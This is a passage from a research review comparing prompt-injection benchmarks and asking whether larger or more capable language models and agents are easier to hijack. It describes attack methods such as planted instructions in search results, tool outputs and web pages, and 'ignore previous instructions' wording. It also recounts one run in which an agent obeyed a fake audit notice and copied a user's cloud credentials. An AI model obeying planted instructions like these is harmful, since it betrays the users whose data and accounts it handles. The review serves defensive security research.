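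Sun and Miceli-Barone tested six families: T5 and FLAN-T5 (61 million to 3 billion parameters), GPT-3 and InstructGPT (350 million to 175 billion), and Llama 2 and its chat version (7, 13 and 70 billion). The usual automatic score for translations was not useful because it compares wording with a reference text, and in one case it rated an answer to the source question higher than a good translation. They therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark, since a translated question should end in one and an answer usually doesn't.

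Without an attack, most families did better as they got larger. Under attack, the results depended on the family, the languages and the prompt:

- GPT-3 and InstructGPT did worse at large sizes when they translated from English into German or French. Accuracy peaked at the second or third of the four sizes and then fell sharply.
- Llama 2 did worse with size in every direction when the prompt had no example translation. With one example, larger models did better, or showed only a mild dip.
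- The chat version of Llama 2 got worse and then better as size increased.
- T5 and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend.

The Llama 2 result is reliable only for translation into English. When translating from English, the model often repeated the English question, which counted as correct because it ends in a question mark. T5 and FLAN-T5 showed the opposite error in German. Their accuracy dropped suddenly because models printed blank space, which the question-mark test counts as a failure even though the models had not been hijacked.

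The language of the question also mattered. Russian offers the fairest comparison, because the same models translated in both directions. Without an attack, their average accuracy was 90.3% on Russian questions and 70.8% on English ones. With an attack, it was 75.6% and 50.5%. Sun and Miceli-Barone think a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best, and they describe this as inverse scaling with the amount of training data. But most of the gap between the languages was there without an attack, so it comes mainly from a tendency to answer questions instead of translating them, and only partly from a weakness to injected instructions.

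This experiment is not fully independent of the contest. The InstructGPT models are mostly the models that McKenzie and colleagues call GPT-3 FeedME, so a quirk of that series would affect both sets of results.

### Newer model families

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) comes closest to rerunning the prize tasks on recent models. It covers nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and performance mostly stayed flat or improved. However, it varied how long the models reasoned, not their size, and the "strong prior" tasks it discusses do not include Prompt Injection. McKenzie and colleagues received GPT-4 results for only five tasks, which also did not include Prompt Injection.

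In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran new tests on recent model families, using the models to rank search results. The attacker adds text to a document to make the model prefer that document. One attack is a direct instruction to choose the document, and the other redefines what counts as relevant. Each attack success rate in the table comes from 4,096 choices between two documents, with one fixed attack per choice. The last column gives the quality of the model's top ten results without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, where an ordinary keyword search scores 0.506.

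| Model | ASR, told to choose the document | ASR, relevance redefined | Ranking quality without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.233 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 0.673 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 0.724 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 0.720 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 0.622 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 0.718 |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 0.746 |
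| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.716 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, and the Gemma results mostly support this. The result for the smallest Gemma model is weak evidence, because it ranks documents much worse than a keyword search and may not have understood the task. Between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the success rate of the direct attack rises from 61% to 96% while ranking quality rises only slightly, so better ranking can hardly explain the increase. The Qwen models don't follow the same pattern. Nearly all of them, including the smallest, choose the injected document when told to, and the attack that redefines relevance works on the 0.6B model, fails on the next two sizes and then works again.

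*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of an older family, Qwen-2.5, on simple commands planted in tool results. ASR was 32.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 37.5% at 1.5 billion, 37.1% at 3 billion, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The three largest models all completed every ordinary task correctly, so the differences among them probably have more to do with how readily they follow planted commands than with how well they can carry them out. But the set contains only 40 different commands, and the 14-billion model ran in a compressed form to fit on one graphics card, so the drop from 7 billion to 14 billion may mean little. Llama-3.1-8B, which did equally well on the ordinary tasks, had an ASR of 27.1%, lower than that of any Qwen model.

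Yu and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. At every size, even 0.5 billion parameters, a probe could tell perfectly from an early layer whether a piece of text served as an instruction or as data. Formatting may have made this easy, but a probe of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still did well on a stricter test that ruled out such cues. So the models obeyed planted commands even though they contained the information needed for source tracking. A larger Qwen model may represent the distinction between instructions and data better, but it doesn't automatically use it to resist those commands.

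### What changes along with size

Testing one family at several sizes can disprove a general claim about scale. The Gemma results show that increasing size doesn't by itself make models safer, and the Qwen results show that it doesn't always make them more vulnerable. But these tests can't show that better instruction following causes any difference in vulnerability, because a larger model also reads more accurately, knows more and has more of the skills that the planted task requires.

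Training may also differ within a family. The smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion each, so the steep rise in loss between the first two sizes reflects more data as well as more parameters. Comparisons that mix families are even less informative. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested models on planted instructions from real web pages, found that small models followed them in 4.2% of runs and large ones in 1.2%, the opposite of the trend in Gemma. But the size groups contained models from different families, and some low rates came from models that failed to produce any usable output.

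Differences in design and training can matter more than size. In Yin and colleagues' tests, Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, ranked documents slightly better than the 4-billion Gemma model. But the direct attack succeeded against it 4.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for Gemma. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Flan-T5's architecture, in which a separate component reads the whole input before the model writes anything. Flan-T5 was also trained differently, so the comparison can't establish whether its architecture or its training protected it.

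A few comparisons in these studies come close to changing only the instruction tuning while keeping size fixed. Their results conflict, even though the contest and the translation study both included OpenAI models with 175 billion parameters. In the contest, the FeedME models had higher losses at large scale than the untuned GPT-3 models of the same sizes, meaning they were worse at resisting the attack. In the translation study, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 resisted the attack much better than the earlier InstructGPT model of the same size. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that instruction tuning, pretraining on computer code or both could be responsible.

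## Comparisons of chat models given text with planted instructions

Three studies from 2023 gave chat models from different developers an ordinary task, such as answering a question about a web page, and planted an extra instruction in the text. The models had no tools, so a hijacked model could only write the wrong reply. Two of the studies found that more capable models were easier to hijack. The third found no such relation, although the abstract of its published version suggests one.

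### A second question in the passage

The third study, by Li and colleagues, tested how models answer questions from search results. In their example, the user asks who plays Doc in *Back to the Future*. The search result is a passage about the actor, Christopher Lloyd, that ends with a planted question about his occupation. The passage contains the answers to both questions. The system prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the search results, and the model is also given four worked examples of good short answers.

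Li and colleagues deliberately planted harmless questions because they wanted to know whether models could tell the user's question from one in the passage, not whether they could recognise malicious content. They also expected that companies' filters might block malicious text and distort the results.

They used two measures. Let A be the model's accuracy on the user's question without an attack, A* its accuracy on the same question under attack, and B its accuracy on the planted question under attack. Then

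performance drop rate = (A − A*) / A

instruction discrimination rate = A* / (A* + B).

The drop rate is the share of original accuracy that the model loses. The discrimination rate compares correct answers to the user's question with correct answers to the planted question. A model that answers only the user's question scores 100%.

The table gives results from the 2023 version of the paper on 500 questions that people typed into Google. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The 2023 version defined the discrimination rate differently, so the last column applies the later formula to the same data. "Base" marks models that were only pretrained.

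| Model | User's question, no attack | User's question, attacked | Planted question | Drop rate | Discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 42.0% | 32.8% | 9.2% | 21.9% | 78% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 39.2% | 29.2% | 2.0% | 25.5% | 94% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 48.6% | 32.4% | 19.8% | 33.3% | 62% |
| LLaMA-30B (base) | 46.4% | 26.2% | 22.4% | 43.5% | 54% |
| LLaMA-2-70B chat | 49.4% | 15.8% | 41.0% | 68.0% | 28% |
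| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 49.2% | 14.8% | 41.8% | 69.9% | 26% |
| LLaMA-2-7B chat | 47.6% | 6.6% | 41.2% | 86.1% | 14% |
| LLaMA-13B (base) | 39.8% | 4.4% | 36.0% | 88.9% | 11% |
| Falcon-40B instruct | 35.0% | 3.2% | 50.4% | 90.9% | 6% |
| Alpaca-7B | 30.4% | 2.4% | 37.8% | 92.1% | 6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 38.4% | 2.6% | 45.8% | 93.2% | 5% |

Vicuna-13B almost never answered the user's question. On a second set of questions, written by trivia enthusiasts, ChatGPT lost only 8% of its accuracy and Falcon-40B lost 93%. Exact matching exaggerates some failures, because a reply that answers both the user's question and the planted one gets no credit. For the published version, three students read the replies to 100 attacked questions and found that Claude-2 and Zephyr-7B often answered both. Their ratings still ranked the models in much the same order as the automatic measures.

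Planted questions reduced accuracy most when they came at the end of the passage. The weaker models got steadily worse as the planted question moved from the start to the end. The three most robust models were less sensitive to its position, but their accuracy also fell clearly when it came last. Most models did better when the user's question came after the passage instead of before it. Li and colleagues suggest that the weaker models concentrate on the last part of the prompt and simply continue from there. The result for the base LLaMA-13B fits this explanation. It lost 88.9% of its accuracy despite having no instruction tuning, so a model can fail this test without having learned to obey commands.

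### Three versions of the conclusion

In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to instruction tuning, writing that tuned models are prone to being "overfitted" to follow any instruction in the prompt. Their results include one direct comparison between a base model, LLaMA-13B, and a model tuned from it, Vicuna-13B. When the planted text was a question about the passage, Vicuna did only slightly worse, losing 93.2% of its accuracy while LLaMA lost 88.9%. Vicuna also lost more accuracy on the trivia questions, but it answered fewer planted questions than LLaMA did. The difference in accuracy loss was much larger when the planted text was a random command unrelated to the passage, with LLaMA losing 38.2% and Vicuna 73.7%.

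This last result supports the obedience hypothesis, but it comes from one pair of models. LLaMA-2-13B chat, which is also instruction-tuned, lost only 8.5% of its accuracy to the same unrelated commands. ChatGPT and Claude-v1, also instruction-tuned, resisted planted questions best.

The main text of the published version, from 2024, makes a different claim, which is that neither size nor skill at following instructions necessarily goes with robustness. It covers eight models and four sets of 1,000 questions. Seven of the models have scores on AlpacaEval, and these bear the claim out:

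- Claude-2 scored 91.4% and was among the three most robust models, along with GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-33B.
- Zephyr-7B scored 90.6%, almost the same, and was the least robust.
- Alpaca-7B scored only 26.5% and was nearly as easy to hijack as Zephyr.
- LLaMA2-70B-Chat had the highest score, 92.7%, and was also among the weaker models under attack.

In the abstract of the same version, however, Li and colleagues write that models with stronger contextual understanding and instruction following "tend to be more easily compromised by injected instructions". The support comes from a further experiment, in which they preceded the planted question with a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The three most robust models lost much more accuracy than they had without the phrase, while the least robust hardly changed.

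But the least robust models' accuracy was already too low to fall much further. In the 2023 results, Vicuna-13B answered only 2.6% of users' questions correctly without such a phrase. The experiment shows that one kind of wording removes part of the stronger models' advantage, not that better instruction followers are easier to hijack overall. The main results contradict that reading of the abstract.

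### Two benchmarks that found a correlation

Yi and colleagues built a benchmark called BIPIA from five tasks: answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and faulty code, and summarising news. They planted 125 instructions at the start, middle or end of the text, which made 86,250 test prompts, and each model answered each prompt once. They measured capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4 had the highest rating and also the highest attack success rate (ASR), 31.0%. ChatGLM-6B had the lowest ASR, 5.3%, and the fourth-lowest rating.

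Across all 25 models, the correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.66 for the text tasks and about zero (−0.03) for the code tasks. Yi and colleagues think the code result is near zero because Chatbot Arena measures general ability, not coding. GPT-4 also recognised and refused some planted requests for code that would damage the user's computer.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 account for much of the overall correlation, since they have the highest ratings and the highest attack success rates (ASRs). Across the other 23 models, the correlation is only about 0.40. Models with similar ratings can also have very different ASRs, probably because of how their developers trained them. WizardLM-13B and Llama2-Chat-70B are four rating points apart, but their ASRs are 7.9% and 18.7%.

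Comparisons within a model family are better evidence for the claim that larger models are easier to hijack. The attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 12.9% and 16.2% across the Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and from 15.0% to 16.8% and 18.7% across the three Llama 2 chat models. It was almost identical for the two WizardLM models, which have 13 and 70 billion parameters.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* measured the capability of its ten models by their number of parameters. In each test, a model had to do one of seven standard language tasks, such as detecting spam, on text with a planted instruction to do another task or the same task on different data. The strongest attack made the user's task look already finished and told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Its average success score was 0.62, where 1 would mean that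 the models always did the planted task correctly.

Because the success score depends partly on skill at the planted task, the researchers also calculated a matching rate, which compares the model's reply under attack with its reply when asked directly to do that task. If skill at the planted task explained why larger models scored higher, model size should have correlated less strongly with the matching rate than with the success score, but the correlations were 0.64 and 0.63, respectively. This counts against that version of the competence explanation, although a small model might still struggle to find the planted task in a longer prompt.

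Ten models are too few to say how strong the relation is. A correlation of 0.63 across ten models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.90, and for Yi and colleagues' 25 models the interval is about 0.33 to 0.83. Both intervals assume that the models are independent, but many share a base model, so the true uncertainty is larger. The size figures are also doubtful. GPT-4 is listed at 1.5 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as the next model, and accounts for about 85% of the variance in size. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and Li and colleagues mark the same estimate of 154 billion for GPT-3.5 as unconfirmed.

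### Opposite results for the same models

The three studies disagree even about individual models. Li and colleagues found Vicuna-33B more robust than Vicuna-13B, but *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* tested the same versions of both and found the larger one easier to hijack, as did Yi and colleagues. The larger Llama 2 chat models kept more of their accuracy in Li and colleagues' 2023 results but had higher attack success rates in BIPIA. The published version of Li and colleagues' study used a different prompt, and in it the 70-billion-parameter model lost its advantage.

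The difficulty of the planted task may explain part of this. In Li and colleagues' test, the planted question is about as easy as the user's, so a weak model can answer it. Alpaca-7B answered planted questions correctly more often than it answered users' questions when there was no attack. BIPIA has some harder instructions, such as to write the reply in a cipher or translate it into a rare language. A small model that tries to follow these and fails counts as having resisted.

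The prompts also differed, as Li and colleagues told every model to ignore instructions in the passage, while the other two studies left such a rule out of their main tests. A model that follows instructions well can make good use of this rule. When Yi and colleagues added a similar reminder and moved the outside text to an earlier turn of the conversation, GPT-4's ASR on emails fell from 15.2% to 9.6%. GPT-4 had been easier to hijack than Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, but became harder to hijack than either after the change.

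The rule can't explain the whole disagreement, though. On web pages, which are much longer than the emails, the same change lowered GPT-4's ASR only from 27.9% to 25.9%, while Vicuna-7B's was 4.1%. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, a warning in the prompt cut the average success score against GPT-4 from 0.75 to 0.38, but had almost no effect when the user's task was to summarise a text.

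### When obeying is a reasonable reading

Many of the planted instructions in these benchmarks are harmless, and nothing in the basic prompt forbids the model to follow them. Some in BIPIA call for a reply with emoji in place of words or with the text reversed, which a model could mistake for the user's preference. Yi and colleagues also removed attacks that could harm people's health or property, so the benchmark contains few of the attacks that would most worry a user.

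Where a test places the text can add to the confusion. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* put the text GPT-4 had to work on in the user's message, so GPT-4 could mistake a planted request for the user's own, as in Zverev and colleagues' test and the Inverse Scaling Prize task. If more capable models more readily follow any apparent request in an unclear prompt, they will have higher ASRs on such tests, even if they would resist an obviously hostile email.

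Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, measured how much these choices matter. They tested every combination of 37 applications, 185 planted tasks and 21 attack wordings, for a total of 143,745 queries. Seven of the applications were the standard laboratory tasks from the 2023 work. The other 30 used real system prompts from OpenAI's GPTs, custom chatbots that anyone can build, with purposes ranging from teaching mathematics to playing a girlfriend from an anime. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the reply addressed the planted task and was not a refusal.

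On Llama 3 8B, ASR per query was 11.9% for the laboratory tasks and 32.0% for the real applications, reaching 66% in the most vulnerable application. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to how open-ended the real applications are. A spam detector should output only a label, so any other request is out of place. But a general chatbot may receive almost any request, so a planted one can look like a second request from the user. Laboratory tasks may therefore underestimate how often deployed models follow planted text. They may also test source tracking more fairly, because in an open-ended application it is sometimes unclear whether the planted request is off-task.

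Whether the request was harmful mattered even more. Llama 3 carried out 48.4% of harmless planted tasks, against 13.3% of those that broke the usage policies of AI companies. About a third of the harmful tasks failed on Llama 3 in every application and with every wording. A model trained to refuse harmful requests would show this difference even if it could not tell who had written them. Harmless instructions are therefore better for isolating source tracking, although a model might follow them because they seem acceptable, even when it recognizes their source. Using harmful instructions rules out that explanation but mixes source tracking with ordinary refusals.

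Cui and colleagues also examined Llama 3's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the model's next word. They used a tool that calculates a focus score from 0 to 1 based on how much attention goes to the original instruction. Without an attack, the score was 0.63 for laboratory tasks and 0.69 for real applications. With a harmless planted task and simple wording, it fell to about 0.47 in both. Cui and colleagues offer the larger drop for real applications as the reason those applications are more vulnerable.

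However, the focus score doesn't predict attack success very well. Elaborate attack wordings, such as role-play requests, lowered the score further, to between 0.36 and 0.38, but succeeded in 24.6% of queries, compared with 39.7% for simple wordings. Attention to planted text may show that the model has processed it, but the model can do so without following the instructions.

### Newer models and older attacks

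Cui and colleagues' main comparison covers only three models, so it can't establish how vulnerability relates to capability. Mixtral-8×22B, much larger than Llama 3 8B, was the easiest to hijack, and GPT-4o-mini was the hardest. Telling the models to ignore conflicting tasks reduced the attack success rate from 19.25% to 6.25% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 29.87% to 24.33% on Llama 3. They conclude that such defences depend on how capable the model is. This agrees with the email result for GPT-4, but OpenAI's training on an instruction hierarchy could also explain GPT-4o-mini's results.

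Most of the simple wordings in this comparison come from the 2023 benchmark, which used techniques that were already public. At that time, simply adding the planted task to the text, without any special technique, gave a success score of 0.62 against GPT-4, compared with 0.75 for the strongest combination. Developers have since had years to train against these wordings, which is the usual drawback of a static attack set. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that defences did worse than their developers had reported once the tests included more varied tasks and attacks adapted to each defence. A new model that resists the 2023 attacks could also do worse under such tests.

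## Tests of agents and the skill a successful hijack needs

An attack on a chat model without tools can succeed just by changing the model's reply. An agent usually has to do more, because the attacker wants it to move money or change a file, which can take several correct tool calls. A weak agent may start to follow the injected instruction but make a mistake halfway and do no harm, so a test that counts only completed attacks will record it as resistant.

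In one attacked run from INFUSE, the command-line benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, the user asked GPT-4o-mini to find and remove insecure cryptography in a Python project. The output of the agent's first command included a fake security audit notice requiring the agent to check the user's cloud credentials before changing any cryptographic code. In its next reasoning step, the model repeated this requirement as if it were real. It then opened the credentials file, wrote the credentials to another file and went back to the user's task.

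The agent needed some skill to find the credentials and copy them correctly. If it had acted on the notice but opened the wrong file, nothing would have leaked.

### Better agents, higher attack rates

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agents had 74 tools, and the longest tasks took 18 calls. The researchers wrote 27 attacker goals and paired each with every user task in the same setting, which made 629 test cases. After each run, a program checked the state of the simulated applications, for example whether money had left an account. The researchers did not use a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

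The main attack was a fixed message, written as if from the user, asking the agent to do the attacker's task before the original one. The table gives the results for all ten models. Targeted ASR is the share of test cases in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal, with one attempt per case.

| Model | Utility, no attack | Targeted ASR | ASR divided by utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% | 43% |
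| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 28.6% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 26.7% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 25.6% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 12.2% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 8.4% | 25% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 1.0% | 4% |

Utility and ASR have a correlation of 0.73 in these figures. Debenedetti and colleagues call this a form of inverse scaling but say it may be unsurprising, because models with low utility often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. The last column corrects for this, but only roughly, because the attacker's tasks may be easier or harder than the user's. Its correlation with utility is only 0.37, which could easily be chance in a sample of ten models. This suggests that much of the apparent inverse scaling came from differences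 in skill.

Skill can't explain all the differences in the table, though. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o completed almost the same share of users' tasks, but the attack worked on GPT-4o four times as often.

The results also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. One goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the ASR for that goal was zero. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of the text the tools returned and some goals were as simple as sending a colleague a link. The same model would have a lower ASR on a benchmark with more goals like the hotel one.

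Wording also affected success rates. Against GPT-4o, a planted to-do note with no further persuasion succeeded in 3.7% of cases. Addressing the model by the wrong name cut the main attack's success rate roughly in half. A fixed message may therefore suit some models better than others. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) takes the criticism of such tests further, arguing that as models improve, a static benchmark increasingly measures how old its attacks are.

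### Unusable output and unfinished attacks

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases, made by pairing each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. Each test starts just after the agent has fetched the planted text and covers what the agent does next.

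About 30% of the attacker instructions the researchers first generated lacked details that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin. The researchers added these details by hand, because an agent that stopped to ask for them would have looked resistant when it merely lacked information.

Weaker agents often produced invalid outputs that broke the required format, repeated the user's tool call or contained nothing of substance. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculated one attack success rate over all runs and another over valid outputs only.

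| Agent | Valid outputs under attack | ASR, all runs | ASR, valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 24.1% | 21.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.1% | 39.2% | 86.9% |
| Claude 2 | 59.8% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6% | 18.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.3% | 23.6% |

Llama 2 13B looks safer than GPT-4 by the first rate and much more vulnerable by the second. The second rate is very uncertain because it rests on only about 18 outputs. It also leaves out invalid runs, which the planted text itself seems to have caused, since Llama 2 13B gave valid output in every test without an attack. The few valid runs that remain may not be typical of how the model treats injected instructions.

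The data-theft cases show the role of skill more clearly because the agent has to complete two steps, first fetching the user's private data and then sending it to the attacker. The next table shows how six sizes of Qwen did, counting all runs.

| Qwen model | Fetched the data | Sent it, after fetching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.0% | 17.5% |
| 1.8 billion | 16.9% | 41.3% |
| 4 billion | 1.5% | 75.0% |
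| 7 billion | 34.2% | 80.1% |
| 14 billion | 17.6% | 85.4% |
| 72 billion | 33.8% | 97.8% |

The share of runs in which the agent fetched the data shows no steady trend with model size. But once an agent had fetched the data, its likelihood of sending it rose with every step up in size. This is good evidence that completing a hijack takes competence, although the 4-billion-parameter model fetched the data in only about eight runs. Some agents may also have stopped because they noticed something suspicious, which would count here as a failure to finish.

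*WASP*, a benchmark from 2025, measured the same gap on working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and a forum like Reddit. Attackers could post only what an ordinary visitor could. Their goals included adding themselves to a project and changing the email address on the user's account. The benchmark tested each of 21 attacker goals with two simple user tasks and two ways of presenting the attack, for 84 cases. A language model judged whether the agent had started to pursue the attacker's goal, and a program checked whether it had achieved it.

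| Model | Started on the attacker's goal | Achieved it | Achieved, as a share of those started |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

The researchers call this "security by incompetence". In one failed attack, the user wanted the agent to comment on an issue in a project. The agent followed a planted link to the account settings, where the attacker wanted it to make the user's profile public. Instead it returned to the user's request, but it had lost the issue's address and couldn't find it again. The software around the agent kept no record of earlier pages, so it was partly responsible for the agent's incompetence.

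o1 was more likely both to start on the attacker's goal and to finish. It would be easy to conclude that stronger models are more dangerous on both counts, but o1 also ran in different software from the other models. When GPT-4o-mini ran in similar software, it started on the attacker's goal in 53.6% of cases, up from 34.5%, and never achieved it. The position of the developer's instructions mattered too. Moving the description of o1's tools from one kind of privileged message to another reduced starts from 85.7% to 58.3%, while completed attacks barely changed, at 15.5%.

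An agent can also avoid an attack by never reading it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that one of the user tasks in WASP, posting a fixed comment on an issue, doesn't require the agent to read the issue. In the paper's modified version of the task, the right comment depends on the issue's contents, so the agent has to process the text containing the attack.

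### Recent models at the command line

INFUSE, published in October 2026, tests 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its 40 user tasks include fixing bugs, setting up software and writing documentation. The agent works in an isolated copy of a computer and issues one shell command per turn, so it can do almost anything a person could at a terminal.

The 56 attacks are attempts to steal data, alter it, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or introduce malicious software packages. Nguyen and colleagues planted them in places an agent would normally read, such as file contents, settings and the output of commands. They ran each attack only on tasks with a suitable place for it. This gave 26,220 runs without any added defence, between 94 and 1,977 per model.

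They scored each run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini read the whole run and judged whether the injection had influenced what the agent did or decided. Automatic checks looked for traces of a completed attack, such as an altered file. The mean ASR per run, averaged across models, was 19.6% by the judge's scoring and 15.4% by the automatic checks. The table shows ten of the models, and its last two columns give the judge's ratings of how often the agent completed the user's task.

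| Model | ASR, judge | ASR, automatic checks | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
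| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |

GPT-5 is an example of a capable agent that an attacker can use without disrupting the user's work. It completed 94.3% of users' tasks under attack but was compromised in 26.3% of runs. GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model, had an ASR of 8.4% but also completed fewer tasks. Dividing each model's ASR by its utility without an attack gives 13% for GPT-5-Nano, 14% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for GPT-5. Lower ability could therefore explain the small difference in ASR between GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5.4, but not the much larger difference between either of them and GPT-5.

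Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of users' tasks when there was no attack, yet its ASR was 29.9%, the third highest of the 19 models. This is evidence against the view that weak agents are safe because they can't carry out attacks. Many of the attacks require only a simple action, such as loosening the permissions on some files or adding a line to a settings file, which an agent may manage even if it can't finish the user's task.

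The judge also counts partial compliance, which needs less skill. The automatic checks found a completed attack in 16.2% of Llama-3.2-3B's runs, about half the judge's figure, while the two figures for GPT-5 are almost the same. This is consistent with the weaker model starting many attacks that it didn't finish. But skill doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-3B had almost twice the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which completed the same share of users' tasks. Llama-3.2-3B may have been more prone to adopt injected instructions.

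Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The attack success rate fell from 29.9% to 22.0% between the two Llama models and from 18.7% to 13.8% between Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. It rose from 20.9% to 25.7% between Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. The Gemma result is the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found when they told models of the same two sizes to prefer a document, so the effect of size depends partly on the task.

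General ability also predicts ASR poorly. ASR correlates only weakly (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The chart behind that figure shows only 16 models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. With so few models, a correlation of −0.28 is compatible with no relation. The link between ASR and run length disappears within a single model, so it doesn't show that agents face more danger the longer they work.

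### What the INFUSE results depend on

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest ASR in the table, 3.2%, but it may not be the most robust model. Nguyen and colleagues capped the cost of each run, typically at about $1.50, and this cut off many of Sonnet's runs. An agent stopped before it reaches an attack, or before it finishes carrying one out, will look safe. Sonnet did recognise some attacks. For example, while writing documentation for the user, it identified a planted request to open remote access to the machine, refused it and continued the task. But because of the cost limit, the overall rate doesn't show how often this happened.

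The judge also missed attacks. Three people labelled a sample of 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. They agreed that the agent had complied in 60 runs, and the judge missed 24 of those. The researchers chose many runs for the sample on which different judge models disagreed, so the error rate across the whole benchmark may be lower. A panel of three judge models from different companies matched the human labels much better, but the researchers used only GPT-4o-mini to score the full benchmark.

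The size of GPT-5.4's advantage over GPT-5 depends on whether the automatic checks or the judge does the scoring, and neither is clearly right. Nguyen and colleagues examined a sample of disagreements and found that the automatic checks were sometimes wrong because the agent had done something for the user that happened to resemble the attack. The judge may also have missed real attacks.

Results may not carry over to other agent software either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. The rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview in Claude Code.

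The researchers repeated only attacks that had already succeeded, so the other software doesn't necessarily block three quarters of all attacks. Some of the repeated attacks might have failed on a second try even in the original software, and the researchers couldn't discover attacks that work only in the other software. Limited competence may also have made some attacks fail, since GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI.

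Other tests support the view that software matters. Zhan and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 with tools described in an ordinary text prompt and with OpenAI's built-in method for calling tools. Among valid outputs, attacks succeeded in 23.6% with the text prompt and 6.6% with the built-in method. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of web agents, likewise notes that security findings often apply only to specific agents.

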